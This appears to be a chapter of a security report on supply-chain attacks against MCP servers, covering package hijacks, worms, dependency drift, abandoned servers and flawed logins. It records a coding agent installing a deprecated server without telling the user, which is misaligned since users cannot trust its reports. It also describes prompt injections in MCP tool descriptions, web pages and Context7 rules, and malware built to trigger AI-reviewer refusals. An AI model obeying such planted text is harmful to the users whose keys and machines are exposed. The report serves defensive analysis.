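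The author called the packages a "security research canary", meant to demonstrate the problem. OSV's *Malicious code in mcp-server-fetch (npm)* (2026) records that Amazon's package scanner still classified mcp-server-fetch as a supply-chain attack, because the people installing it had not agreed to send anything. The record also includes GitHub's warning to treat any affected computer as fully compromised. That seems too strong for the code Amazon described, which sent identifying details but no passwords or files. A criminal could have published code under the same names that sent far more. In July another package, mcp-server-pg, collected the user's name and the email addresses of people who had worked on a project, according to OSV's *Malicious code in mcp-server-pg (npm)* (2026).

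The OSV records don't include how many agents installed any of these. The best evidence that people and programs request unregistered names comes from outside MCP. Eriksen and colleagues at Aikido registered 128 command names that appeared in existing documentation or code but that nobody had claimed, and these drew 121,539 downloads in seven months. Three names, all for ordinary developer tools, accounted for 79% of the downloads. Automated build systems probably made many of the requests, so the total does not show how often agents guess wrong.

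*Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* describes another of Eriksen's experiments. A language model had invented the package name react-codeshift by blending two real ones. The name appeared in a set of Skills that other developers copied, until 237 repositories contained instructions for agents to run a package that did not exist. Eriksen registered the name in January 2026. The package had about 74 downloads on the first day, mostly from scanners, and 12 more over the next five days. Eriksen attributes those 12 to agents following the instructions, although download counts cannot distinguish an agent from a person.

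Twelve downloads is a small number, but the attack also takes little effort. One npm registration reaches every agent that makes the same mistake, and agents may make the same mistake repeatedly because many of them run on the same few models. A person typing a name may notice that it looks wrong, and *package security problems for ai agents* (2026) identifies the loss of this check as the main reason agents make attacks on names worse. Agents' knowledge can also be out of date. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* that they install abandoned servers they know from their training data.

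## Taking over a genuine server

It is easy to publish a fake server but hard to get people to install it. An attacker who takes over a genuine server avoids that difficulty, because its users already trust it and many of their hosts will run whatever its publisher releases next. The attacker only needs control of something that belongs to the publisher, which for Alice's weather server could be her npm login, a token that lets a program publish for her, permission to change her code on GitHub, or her GitHub name if she ever gives it up.

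### Stolen logins and tokens

Until late 2025, the most useful credential for an attacker to steal was a classic npm token, which could stay valid indefinitely and let anyone who held it publish new versions of its owner's packages. GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025) set mid-November as the date for revoking these tokens, and npm completed the change in December, according to The Hacker News' *npm’s Update to Harden Their Supply Chain, and Points to Consider* (2026). Publishers who log in by hand now get a session that typically lasts two hours, and by default npm asks them for a second proof of identity, such as a one-time code, before it accepts a release.

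Attackers can get past this by fooling a person. Those who took over chalk, a popular JavaScript package, used an email to trick its maintainer into giving up both the login and a one-time code. A two-hour session gives an attacker enough time, because uploading a malicious version takes minutes. Publishers can also still create 90-day tokens that skip the second proof, and The Hacker News considers these tokens extremely similar to the old ones.

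GitHub credentials can be just as useful, and attackers steal them in bulk. Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026) reports a campaign, discovered by Aikido in November, in which an attacker used 4,837 stolen accounts to propose a small change in 61,764 repositories and test where the accounts could change the code. Of these proposals, 10,431 went to repositories that the account holder didn't own but could write to, for example through an employer. The attacker's code ran in more than 1,800 repositories and sent back keys from their automated jobs.

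At least 50 of the affected people seem to publish packages, though Aikido thinks the attacker mainly wants the keys. The count covers repositories of every kind, so it gives an idea of how much write access criminals hold, but not of how many MCP servers they could reach with it.

### How push access became the power to publish

In September 2026 an attacker used write access to one GitHub repository to put malware into @dforge-core/dforge-mcp, an MCP server on npm. The @dforge-core scope did not stop the attacker, who published through the owner's own release system. The security company CloudSEK reported the attack on 20 September, and Infosecurity Magazine summarised its findings.

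The project used trusted publishing, an npm feature that replaces long-lived tokens. The maintainer specifies on npm which GitHub repository, and which workflow in it, may publish the package. A workflow is a file of instructions that GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, runs when a certain event happens, such as a maintainer marking a new version. During the run, GitHub issues a signed token that identifies the workflow, and npm exchanges that token for short-lived permission to publish. npm recommends this method because it leaves no lasting secret to steal. But the workflow file is stored in the repository, so anyone who can change the repository may be able to change how and when the workflow publishes the package.

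The attacker could already push changes to the main branch, the primary copy of the code. CloudSEK could not establish how the attacker got this access, but suspects that a malicious extension or package had infected a developer's machine. On 9 September the attacker changed three lines so that any push to the main branch would start the release workflow, and fourteen minutes later rewrote the workflow to publish without anyone's involvement. The first malicious release, version 0.2.20, failed and broke installation of the package. Version 0.2.21 worked and remained the latest version for 35 minutes and 38 seconds. In all, the attacker used the maintainer's account for 105 minutes.

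CloudSEK found no exploited flaw in GitHub, npm or any package. It describes each step as "an authorised action taken with a stolen key".

The malware, which CloudSEK calls GHAPPIER, was a single line in a 99-kilobyte file. It started a four-stage chain that ended in a program that let the attacker run commands on the victim's machine and deleted itself from the disk as it ran. The chain began when the MCP server started, not when npm installed the package, so disabling npm's installation scripts, a common precaution, would not have stopped it. For people who use a package runner, the server starts almost immediately after installation.

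Anyone whose host fetched and started the latest version during those 35 minutes could have run the malware. The danger continued after the release was withdrawn, because a lockfile, which records the exact version of each package a project uses, may still contain 0.2.21, and every stage of the attack still responded five days later. CloudSEK advises users to pin version 0.2.22 and to treat any lockfile containing 0.2.21 as a warning sign in itself.

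Nobody knows how many people ran it. CloudSEK found no evidence that any organisation was compromised. The package may have had few users; it was still at a pre-release version in May, according to Pkg Stats' *@dforge-core/dforge-mcp*. But any victims had little chance of finding out, because when CloudSEK published its report, eleven days after the attack, the maintainer had issued no warning and neither OSV nor GitHub's database had an entry for it.

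The attacker's identity is also uncertain. CloudSEK found GHAPPIER in 73 files across 22 accounts and at least 65 public repositories. Another victim's repository held a second piece of malware that exactly matched PolinRider, a campaign OpenSourceMalware has tracked since March. PolinRider steals credentials, so CloudSEK considers it the most likely route into the maintainer's account. Other researchers attribute PolinRider to North Korea, but CloudSEK's one independent check did not confirm this. The match is good evidence of a link between the two campaigns, though attackers can share code.

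The second piece of malware read its settings from an empty transaction on the Ethereum blockchain. The transaction cost the attackers about $0.20 and left defenders with no web domain to suspend.

Some projects make this kind of takeover even easier. In a June 2026 attack on Red Hat's npm packages, push access to any branch was enough to publish, according to BoostSecurity (2026). Activity from the account involved continued for about nine and a half hours. BoostSecurity thinks Red Hat was very likely already revoking credentials during that time, and notes that an attacker who holds a maintainer's credentials is hard to remove.

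The dforge-mcp attack came after GitHub had tightened many defaults in npm and GitHub Actions. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) describes these changes, made between March and July. npm also offers staged publishing, in which a workflow submits a release and a maintainer must approve it with a second proof of identity. This would have stopped an unattended release, unless the attacker also held the second proof. But projects have to opt in, and npm left direct publishing on for those that had set up trusted publishing before 20 May.

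### What provenance attestation can prove

Version 0.2.21 carried a valid provenance attestation, a signed record of which repository and build process produced a package. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, contrasts this with a registry's ordinary signature, which shows that a file matches what somebody uploaded. That signature protects against tampering on the way to the user, but a release uploaded with a stolen token is signed in the same way as a genuine one.

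Suppose Alice publishes her weather server with provenance. GitHub runs her workflow on its own machines and issues a token that identifies it. Sigstore, a set of public signing services, checks the token and issues a short-lived certificate containing the build information. The signed statement links the package to its repository, the workflow file and the exact commit, or saved version of the code. According to npm's *Generating provenance statements*, the record then goes into a public log designed to reveal tampering. npm adds a separate statement that an authorised user published the package. npm's *Viewing package provenance* describes a green check mark on the package's page that anyone can follow to the commit, the workflow file and the log entry.

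This helps close the gap that limited Kraishan's census, because a reviewer can start from the npm package and find its source and build instructions. An attacker who wants valid provenance therefore has to leave evidence in the repository or its build process. The attestation for the malicious dforge-mcp release is still in Sigstore's log and identifies the attacker's commit.

But nothing in the process examines the code. GitHub builds what the repository contains, and Sigstore signs a record of the build. The record for dforge-mcp was accurate, since the package came from the project's repository and release workflow. "Provenance attests where an artefact was built, not whether its source was honest," CloudSEK said. The npm documentation gives the same warning. OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, advises users to follow the links and judge the package for themselves, but someone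 who just wants a weather server is unlikely to do so.

Attackers have done the same to far more popular packages. On 4 August someone took over the GitHub account behind keyv, a library with roughly 127 million weekly downloads, and released malicious versions with valid provenance, according to SC Media's *Inside the fourth wave of the Shai-Hulud npm worm*. StepSecurity found valid attestations on packages infected by the TanStack worm too. The SC Media column argues that developers have started to treat proof of a package's origin as proof of good intent. *Why “Trusted Publishing” Can’t Save Us from Social Engineering* (Adventures in Nodeland, 2026) raises a similar concern after the compromise of Axios, another npm package.

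Attestations are more useful against stolen publishing tokens. When attackers compromised the Python package Ultralytics in December 2024, the first malicious releases came from the project's own workflow and had valid attestations. The attackers uploaded a later batch with a leaked token. That batch had no attestations, so investigators could tell the two apart, as Nesbitt recounts.

PyPI's project pages now warn users when a project stops providing attestations, or when a release comes from a different repository or workflow than before, according to Help Net Security's *PyPI makes release attestations easier to find with new security tab* (2026). A missing attestation is weak evidence, because many projects have never used them. Similar warnings on npm would probably have missed GHAPPIER, because the attacker edited the existing workflow file instead of adding a new one. Trusted publishing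 required this, since it accepts releases only from the workflow file that the maintainer has named. CloudSEK recommends an alert for changes to the conditions that trigger a release workflow.

### Leaked tokens and abandoned names in MCP registries

Li and Gao looked for similar openings in the 67,057 registry entries they collected in June and July 2025. Of these, 52,539 came from four directories (mcp.so, MCP Market, MCP Store and Pulse MCP) and the rest from Smithery and npm. In the four directories, 99.16% of entries pointed to public GitHub repositories, so anyone who controlled the GitHub account usually controlled the listed server.

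In some cases, an attacker could have copied a working credential from a web page. The directory mcp.so lets developers post an example configuration for their server and offers a template meant for GitHub's own MCP server, which needs a GitHub token. Some developers misunderstood the template and pasted in their own tokens, even for servers unrelated to GitHub. Li and Gao scanned 5,659 configurations and found nine GitHub tokens. They tested each with a single request for public user information, and five still worked in July 2025. Such a token can let its holder change the owner's public repositories.

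Attackers no longer seem able to find working tokens this way. Li and Gao sent mcp.so a list of the affected servers and got no reply, but when they later repeated the scan, they found only one token, which had expired. They don't say whether mcp.so or the developers removed the others. Removing a token from a page does not revoke it, so anyone who had already copied it could use it until it expired or its owner revoked it.

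Abandoned account names were a more common weakness. Li and Gao found 1,379 dead links in the four directories, and in 212 cases anyone could register the GitHub account name. GitHub frees the name of a deleted account after 90 days. An attacker could then register it and recreate the missing repository, so the old listing would lead to the attacker's code. This would affect people who follow the listing later but would not change copies already installed.

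Renamed accounts are more dangerous because their old links still work. Suppose Alice changes her GitHub username from "alice" to "alice-weather". GitHub redirects her old address to the new one, so neither she nor her users have any reason to update their links. If an attacker then registers "alice" and creates a repository with the same name as hers, the redirect stops and the old address leads to the attacker's version. Li and Gao found 304 accounts vulnerable to this attack. In 139 cases the developer had also submitted the server under the new name, so a user could see both listings and choose the wrong one.

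These totals are sums over the four directories, so a server listed in two of them may count twice. Li and Gao also checked only whether GitHub still had an account under each name. A missing account doesn't quite show that an attacker could take over the repository, because GitHub retires the names of repositories that people copied more than 100 times in the week before the owner renamed or deleted the account. This rule probably protects few MCP servers, since most have hardly any users.

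Li and Gao also found 408 groups of MCP packages on npm whose names differed only in an added word, such as "-mcp" or "-mcp-server". In 80.6% of the groups (about 329), different developers maintained the packages. Most of these packages may be legitimate, since two developers can easily write servers for the same service. But the similar names make it hard to tell which package a company endorses.

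These are openings, not observed attacks. Li and Gao did not register the abandoned names or publish servers to the registries, and they report no case of an attacker doing so.

Abandoned GitHub names were still a problem in 2026. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) reports Bloom Security's finding that an abandoned name could let an attacker publish other people's npm packages. When a maintainer set up trusted publishing, npm recorded the repository by its name. It did not check the permanent numbers that GitHub gives each repository and owner and includes in the token it issues to a workflow. If the maintainer renamed, transferred or deleted the repository, someone else could claim the old name, add a workflow with the right filename and publish the package.

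Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, which together have over a million downloads a month. It carried out the whole attack on a package of its own, and the resulting release had a valid provenance attestation. Bloom has not named the exposed packages, so it isn't clear whether any are MCP servers. Golan Myers, a researcher at Bloom, said nobody knows whether attackers used the flaw.

GitHub announced a fix on 2 October. A new trusted publishing set-up now expires after 48 hours unless the project publishes with it, and the first successful release ties it to the repository's permanent identity. GitHub has not said whether it did the same for older set-ups that had already published. Bloom says npm's equivalent for GitLab, another code-hosting service, has the same weakness.

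The fix applies to publishing on npm, but links in MCP directories can still lead to whoever now holds an old account name. The official MCP registry could have a related problem, because it grants names such as io.github.alice based on a GitHub login. If it checks only the account name, a stranger who registered "alice" after the original owner gave it up could publish new versions of her entry.

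Users can check that an npm package's provenance attestation identifies the repository they expect. If somebody has taken over the package through an abandoned name, the attestation will show the old name, which will look correct to users who don't know that the project has moved.

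## Code that arrives through dependencies and automatic updates

An honest publisher with secure accounts can still deliver malicious code, because most of the code in an MCP server comes from other people. Alice wrote the part of her weather server that fetches forecasts, but she relies on dependencies for nearly everything else, and those have dependencies of their own. An attacker who takes over any of these packages can reach her users without changing her code, her registry entry or anyone's configuration file.

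The attackers who tricked chalk's maintainer in September 2025 used the maintainer's account to publish malicious versions of 18 packages, which together had more than 2 billion downloads a week. Stacklok's *Examining the impact of npm supply chain attacks on MCP* points out that these packages were indirect dependencies of the official MCP software kit for TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so they could have reached any server built with it. A package runner downloads every dependency, direct or indirect, and all of them run with the server's access to the machine. Although chalk only adds colour to terminal text, a malicious version could have read the same files and keys as the server.

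The malware targeted cryptocurrency wallets and was on npm only briefly. Stacklok, which makes software for isolating MCP servers, says a significant percentage of the npm-based servers it scanned were at risk, but it gives no number and reports no victims.

### How the LiteLLM malware reached an MCP user

In March 2026 a poisoned dependency, LiteLLM, reached someone through an MCP server. LiteLLM is a Python library for using models from many providers. Akamai (2026) traces the attack to a group called TeamPCP, which first tampered with Trivy, a free tool that scans software for known vulnerabilities. On 19 March the group put malicious code into 76 of the 77 versions of the component that runs Trivy inside GitHub Actions. This appears to have exposed the credentials of every project that ran the component while the malicious code was in place. LiteLLM used Trivy to check its releases. On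 24 March the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, reportedly with credentials stolen from LiteLLM's release system.

According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the first of the two compromised versions appeared at 10:39 UTC, and PyPI blocked both after about 40 minutes. In that time, one reached an engineer at FutureSearch, which uses AI models to do research for its customers. FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor* reports that Cursor tried to start an MCP server the company had mostly stopped using. The server needed LiteLLM but did not specify a version, so uvx fetched the newest one, which the attackers had uploaded minutes earlier. The engineer had not asked for an update or called a tool.

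The malware searched for private keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. It ran every time Python started, and because it also started Python itself, it kept launching new copies until the engineer's computer froze with about 11,000 processes running. Without this mistake by the attackers, the engineer might not have noticed anything, so other MCP users may have run the same malware without knowing. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports minimal damage to the company and no leak of user data.

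FutureSearch later counted 47,000 downloads of the malicious versions in 46 minutes, many of them probably automatic, and found that 88% of the packages that depend on LiteLLM had no protection against those versions. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that in August the security company Hudson Rock linked a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in the attack to 2,488 company domains. That figure covers every route into those companies. LiteLLM names MCP servers as one possible route, alongside agent frameworks and other tools, but nobody has counted how many victims were running an MCP server.

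Attackers compromised LiteLLM again on 21 October. They used one LiteLLM engineer's GitHub account to change the release process and start a release, a second engineer's to approve it, and a third's to delete the records. Requiring a second person's approval could not stop them because they already controlled that person's account. The malicious version, 1.107.0, was available on PyPI for 104 minutes.

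In the March attack, people who ran LiteLLM from its official container image were safe because LiteLLM builds that image with pinned dependencies. In the October attack, the image itself contained the malware, under labels such as "latest" and "main-stable" that LiteLLM moves to each new build. People who had asked for a specific earlier version still received clean code.

### The worms that touched MCP

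The LiteLLM attackers chose their target, but a worm is malware that spreads by itself, without anyone choosing each target. The Shai-Hulud worm first appeared in September 2025. According to Akamai's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), it steals a token that can publish to npm, finds every package the token covers, adds itself to each one and republishes them all. It can therefore infect an MCP server if the maintainer installs an infected package for some other project.

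On 11 May 2026 TeamPCP released a new version of the worm through TanStack, a popular family of JavaScript libraries. The attackers proposed a change to TanStack's code, and a flaw in the automated check of that proposal let them plant a file in a cache that build jobs share. Eight hours later a maintainer accepted a legitimate change from someone else, and the release workflow loaded the planted file. The worm then took publishing tokens from the machine's memory, so the infected packages carried the valid attestations that StepSecurity found. The Hacker News reports that the attack affected 42 TanStack packages, and that the security company OX Security counted more than 170 packages across npm and PyPI as the worm spread.

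One of these was the MCP server @squawk/mcp. OSV's *Malicious code in @squawk/mcp (npm)* (2026) lists versions 0.9.1 to 0.9.5 as affected. GitHub's warning of full compromise seemed too strong for the "canary" packages, but it fits this case. The worm stole credentials and added itself to the settings of Claude Code and Visual Studio Code, so uninstalling the package did not remove it. The record does not include the number of users.

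Cleaning up after this worm is also dangerous. The Hacker News reports that the worm checks every minute whether the victim has revoked a particular token and, if they have, deletes the contents of their home folder. Victims therefore need to disconnect the infected computer and copy its disk before they revoke anything, although the OSV record advises them to replace all their keys immediately from a different computer.

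A malicious dependency can also install its own MCP server. In February 2026 Socket found 19 npm packages that spread in a similar way, many with misspelt names such as "claud-code". According to The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Packages Harvest Crypto Keys, CI Secrets, and API Tokens* (2026), the malware added a hostile MCP server to the settings of Claude Code, Claude Desktop, Cursor and two other coding tools. The server offered three harmless-looking tools whose descriptions contained hidden instructions to collect the user's private keys. The malware could already steal keys directly, so the server was probably a backup that would keep working after the user removed the package. This part of the attack began at least 48 hours after installation, so a quick test of the package would not catch it.

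In June a variant called Hades spread on PyPI. It infected several genuine tools for biologists, but its connection to MCP is weaker. SC Media's *Mini Shai-Hulud ‘Hades’ variant affects 23 PyPI package versions* lists langchain-core-mcp among the new packages that the attackers created with MCP and AI themes. These were fake packages with plausible names, not infected MCP servers. langchain-core-mcp contained only a program that searched the computer for the main malware and ran it. Socket, which found the packages, suspects that the attackers meant to deliver the malware separately.

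@squawk/mcp is the only genuine MCP server among these cases, and its users would have received the malware as an ordinary update. The attackers in February and June instead used MCP as a hiding place and a name that attracts developers.

### How a pinned server can still change

Users can protect themselves from a bad release of a server by pinning the server's version, but this does not pin its dependencies. Suppose Bob pins Alice's weather server to exactly version 2.0.0. That version needs a package for making web requests, and accepts version 1.2.3 or any later 1.2 release. Developers often allow such a range so that they get bug fixes automatically.

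On Monday, Bob's package runner installs Alice's 2.0.0 with version 1.2.3 of the web package. On Wednesday, an attacker steals that package's publishing token and releases 1.2.4. On Thursday, the runner rebuilds the installation. It again selects Alice's 2.0.0, as Bob asked, but it now installs 1.2.4 of the web package because that is the newest version in the range. Bob's computer then runs the attacker's code, even though Bob changed nothing and Alice published no new release. Stacklok notes that the September 2025 attackers used this kind of small version increase, so even a narrow range would have accepted their releases.

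Alice could require exactly version 1.2.3, but this would pin only her direct dependencies. The web package may accept a range of versions for its own dependencies, and Alice does not control those.

A lock file solves this problem because it covers indirect dependencies as well as direct ones and usually records each package's hash along with its version. A program that installs from the lock file downloads only those versions and compares each file with the recorded hash. In Bob's case, it would have installed 1.2.3 again on Thursday. If an attacker had replaced the 1.2.3 file, the hashes would not have matched and the installation would have stopped. MCP Security Standard's *MCP-SUPPLY-01*, a draft checklist, suggests testing this by changing a hash in the lock file and confirming that the installation fails.

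A lock file preserves any malware that was already present when the developer made it, such as dforge-mcp 0.2.21. It also works only if the installer reads it, and package runners may not.

### Corelight's test of pinned servers

Zorz (2026), in *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think*, reports that Corelight, which sells network-monitoring products, found that an administrator's computer in its own lab ran one fixed release of an MCP server with 15 different sets of dependencies in five weeks, although nobody had changed the configuration. Of the server's 69 packages, 23 changed versions, including the MCP software kit and the packages that handled encryption and login tokens.

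Each configuration entry named an exact release, PyPI version or Git commit. For one server written by volunteers, the project also supplied a lock file with hashes. But uvx ignored the lock file and used the package's list of acceptable versions, so it chose versions of about 60 packages again from PyPI each time it rebuilt the installation. In one week, the servers on that computer made more than 1,600 connections to 11 management systems, including the company's firewall.

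uvx does not rebuild at every start. The AI assistant started one server 162 times in a week, and most of those starts reused an installation that uvx had saved. Even so, the saved files contained 19 separate builds of the same release, about one every two days. How often a computer rebuilds matters because attackers' releases tend to survive only briefly. If rebuilds happen at random times, two days apart on average, the chance that one falls within a 40-minute attack like the first one on LiteLLM is:

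40 minutes ÷ 2,880 minutes = 1.4%

This applies only to servers that would accept the malicious version. Each attack is a small risk to one user, but among 10,000 such computers, about 140 would install the malware. The attacker cannot choose which ones, but that hardly matters for stealing passwords in bulk. The risk also grows with the number of packages, since an attack on any of the 60 would be enough.

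Corelight then reviewed 35 MCP servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them (66%), the recommended installation downloaded dependencies from a public registry, either at every launch or each time someone installed the server or built a container image of it. A server that may fetch code at every launch is riskier, because it exposes its user for as long as it stays in the configuration rather than only once, at installation. The 35 servers were not a random sample, so the share among all MCP servers could be quite different. James Lagermann, who led the work, said that every administrator he had spoken to used at least one server with the problem, but he did not say how many administrators that was.

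To test the remedy, Corelight froze five servers by pinning each to one commit, installing it once from a lock file with hashes, and turning off its update checks. It also had the assistant launch the installed program directly instead of through a package runner. The assistant started the five servers 457 times over the next two weeks, and every time the list of installed packages matched the list from the first day. Without the freeze, each server would have been rebuilt about seven times, at one rebuild every two days. The test was short and covered only five servers, but a longer test would probably give the same result, since nothing in the set-up could download new code.

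Lagermann also reported the weakness to the maintainers of the 23 public servers, or to the services that list them. One vendor is completely repackaging its server, and a company that hosts an exchange for AI agents now checks submissions for the weakness.

### What freezing costs

Frozen code goes out of date. When Corelight froze one server, 40 of its packages, including some that affected security, were already older than the versions uvx would have fetched that day, because the lock file was only as recent as the project's last update to it.

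The official example server for Git, the system developers use to track changes to code, has a setting that is supposed to confine it to one repository. *A nested .git file let the Git MCP server out* (rulestack, 2026) reports that such a file inside the repository allowed the server to leave it, until release 2026.10.28 fixed the flaw. Someone who froze the server's version in September would still have the flaw, while someone who ran the newest release through uvx would probably have the fix.

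Freezing therefore trades one risk for another, and the right balance depends on how quickly the user learns of new flaws. Lagermann checks his own servers for known vulnerabilities every night and updates any affected server the next morning. Few individual users would do this, but they might get most of the benefit by deliberately updating every week or two, because the LiteLLM and dforge-mcp releases were each available for less than two hours. That would not always work, as the malicious version of postmark-mcp was available for more than a week.

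A catalogue can pin versions and review updates for its users. Docker, a company that makes software for running programs in containers, pins the servers in its MCP catalogue to a particular commit. Each update arrives as a separate proposal, which Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex check for risky or malicious changes before a person decides whether to accept it. AI reviewers can read far more code than people, but attackers have begun to plan for them. The Hades malware opened with a request for help making biological and nuclear weapons, apparently so that a model asked to analyse the file would refuse. Socket said this would not fool ordinary scanners, which search for known patterns, but could hinder systems that ask a model first. In Docker's process, a refusal by the model should make the person suspicious.

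### Abandoned servers that agents remember

Updates help only if someone still maintains the server, and coding agents often install servers that are no longer maintained. Glow Labs, part of a company that sells security software, calls this pattern MCPhantom. For a study that Zorz reported on in November 2026, it read transcripts of real sessions in which a coding agent installed or suggested a deprecated MCP server, one whose maintainers advise people to stop using it. In 98% of the sessions, the agent appeared to have taken the package's name from its training data. In the other 2%, the user had asked for the old package by name.

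Glow Labs looked only at sessions that involved a deprecated server, so the 98% figure describes where the name appeared in those sessions, not how often agents choose a deprecated server. That rate could be anywhere from rare to routine. The transcripts also show what an agent wrote but not where it learned a name. The pattern occurred across several products, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, and with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, so it is not limited to one product or one company's models.

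In one case, a developer asked an agent for a GitHub server. GitHub maintains its own, but the agent installed an older one that Anthropic had published as an example, from a repository that, according to its page, will receive no security updates. In another session, the agent checked npm and learned that the package was deprecated, but installed it anyway without telling the user.

Glow Labs found four serious flaws in these old example servers. The worst is in a server that lets an agent control a web browser. A hidden instruction on a web page could make the agent start any program on the computer instead of the browser, and the user's approval for web browsing would be enough to allow it. Zorz reports no known attacks that use the flaw.

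The maintainers closed Glow Labs' report as out of scope, replying that they had archived the server in May 2025 and no longer maintained it, so no fix would come from that repository. They offered to consider marking the npm package as deprecated, which would show a warning, but npx still installs deprecated packages. They also cannot easily withdraw such packages, because npm lets an owner remove an established package only if it had fewer than 300 downloads in the past week, has only one owner, and is not a dependency of any other public package. The old GitHub server has six owners and had 185,239 downloads in a single week.

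Glow Labs counted 17.3 million downloads of the deprecated packages since July 2025. An unknown share came from automated systems, as with other download counts, but five of the packages are still among the 100 most downloaded MCP packages on npm.

Abandoned servers combine the risks of frozen and unfrozen code. The server's own flaws remain because nobody publishes fixes, but its dependencies can still change, because a package runner keeps fetching new releases of any package for which the server accepts a range of versions. FutureSearch had mostly stopped using its server, but Cursor still started it, and the server downloaded the LiteLLM malware.

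## Attacks on remote servers and on the platforms that servers share

Lock files protect people who run a server on their own machine, but users of a remote server have no package to lock. Suppose Alice stops offering her weather server as a package and runs it on a rented machine instead. Her code may still be public on GitHub, but Bob no longer installs it, so he cannot tell whether the machine runs the same code. Moshe Siman Tov Bustan of the security company OX Security makes this point in The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026).

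Alice can change the code on her remote server without telling Bob, just as she can change her tool list. A provenance attestation can't help him, because it describes a package and he never receives one. Proving that a server is what its operator says it is remains on the to-do list of the Model Context Protocol project's security group.

Bob gains some protection, because malware that arrives through one of Alice's dependencies now runs on her machine instead of his. But it can read every user's requests and credentials there.

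### Where the listed addresses lead

In October 2026 OX analysed 15,465 listings from five registries and found 5,095 distinct hostnames. About 117 of these (2.3%) no longer led to any machine. Six were on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year each. The buyer would take over the server's listing and receive requests from every host that still had the address in its settings, perhaps with credentials attached. There may be few such hosts, because the server has already stopped working and active users have probably noticed.

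Another 0.45% (about 23 hostnames) used consumer tunnelling services, which give a program on a personal computer a public address. Users of these servers depend on the security of somebody's personal computer. OX also reports that 15.6% of the hostnames led to machines outside the United States, including 19 in China and 18 in Russia. That matters to a company with rules about where its data may go, but a server is not dangerous just because it is in another country.

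None of these findings is an attack, and OX does not report that anyone had bought one of the expired domains or that any server had stolen data. The expired domains are the most serious risk because an attacker could use them immediately and cheaply. A harmless address can also lead somewhere else later, as happened with the 370 servers in Kraishan's census that moved to a different host.

Most MCP marketplaces seem to have weak checks. According to OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, nine of the eleven registries the company tested accepted a malicious trial entry. OX's claim that marketplaces have no vetting goes too far, though, since Glama says it builds and tests the servers it lists.

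### Open servers and flawed logins

If a server requires no login, an attacker can use its tools without taking control of it. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 28,715 candidate addresses from two search engines for internet-connected devices and confirmed 7,973 live MCP servers. Of these, 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools without a login, 29% relied on a fixed key, and 30.45% used OAuth. Padilla's smaller scan put the share of open servers at about 23%, so the figure depends heavily on where researchers look.

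Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues examined were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data, but one was a company's internal customer database, which the company had mistakenly put online without a login. Anyone who connected could search more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

OAuth should be safer, but it has several steps that a developer can get wrong. When Bob connects to a server that uses it, his host registers with the server and gives it a callback address. Bob logs in through his browser and approves the connection. The server then sends a one-time code to that address, and the host exchanges the code for a token that gives it access to Bob's account.

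Zhou and colleagues tested 119 MCP servers that use OAuth and found at least one flaw in every one. On 114 of them, anyone could register any callback address, which is where the authorization code goes after a user logs in. An attacker could register their own address and send a user a link to the genuine login page. When the user logged in, the attacker would receive the code and could exchange it for a token to the user's account. On 72 servers the approval page did not show where the code would go, so even a careful user had little chance of noticing. The damage can also spread beyond the MCP server, because 81 of the 119 connect to another service on the user's behalf, such as a document store or a database.

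These 119 servers are not a representative sample of the 2,428 that use OAuth, and the share of flawed servers overall is probably lower. The researchers needed servers that let hosts register automatically, which is the feature behind the most common flaw, and they had to leave out 316 that had strict company access controls. They also stopped before taking over anyone's real account, so they showed that the attack was possible but not whether criminals had used it.

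Part of the cause is that MCP added its login rules late. The first version of the protocol required no login for remote servers. The OAuth rules followed in March 2025 and changed that June and November. Zhou and colleagues think many developers built only what they needed to get a connection working.

### Smithery: one credential for more than 3,000 servers

A flaw in a hosting platform can expose every server on it at once, whereas stealing a login code requires each victim to click a link. Smithery builds and runs servers from GitHub repositories that developers provide. In June 2025, GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, discovered that Smithery's build process did not check whether the folder a developer chose to build from was inside the repository. If a developer named a folder outside it, the build machine would copy everything in that folder to a place where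 the developer's own instructions could read it.

GitGuardian submitted a test server and used this flaw to read the home folder of the account that ran the builds. The folder contained a credential for Fly.io, the cloud company whose machines Smithery rented. Smithery's build system used the credential to store finished servers, but anyone who had it could also run commands on any machine in Smithery's account. The account held 3,243 applications, mostly MCP servers but also parts of Smithery's own systems. On one server, GitGuardian recorded the incoming traffic and found a client's API key, the credential a program presents to an online service.

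An attacker could have done the same on every server in the account. GitGuardian estimates that thousands of clients' keys to hundreds of services could have leaked, but it found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. GitGuardian reported the problem on 13 June. Smithery replaced the credential and partly fixed the build process the next day, then completed the fix on 15 June.

The developers of those 3,000 servers had made no mistake, and their users could not have detected an attack. Users could only have limited the damage by giving each server a key with limited permissions or an early expiry date. According to GitGuardian, most MCP servers use fixed, long-lived keys, so a thief could have kept using the stolen ones until their owners replaced them.

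OAuth tokens would have helped, but they don't remove the danger of storing many customers' credentials in one place. In 2025 attackers exploited the way Salesloft, a sales-software company, stored its customers' OAuth credentials. GitGuardian expects more attacks of this kind, since one break-in can reach hundreds of companies.

### ContextCrush: hostile text from a genuine server

A popular server can also pass on an attacker's text without being hacked. Context7, run by Upstash, gives coding assistants current documentation for software libraries. Anyone with a GitHub account could add a library, along with "Custom Rules" that tell assistants how to use its documentation. Researchers at Noma Labs found that Context7 delivered these rules to assistants exactly as written, and named the flaw ContextCrush.

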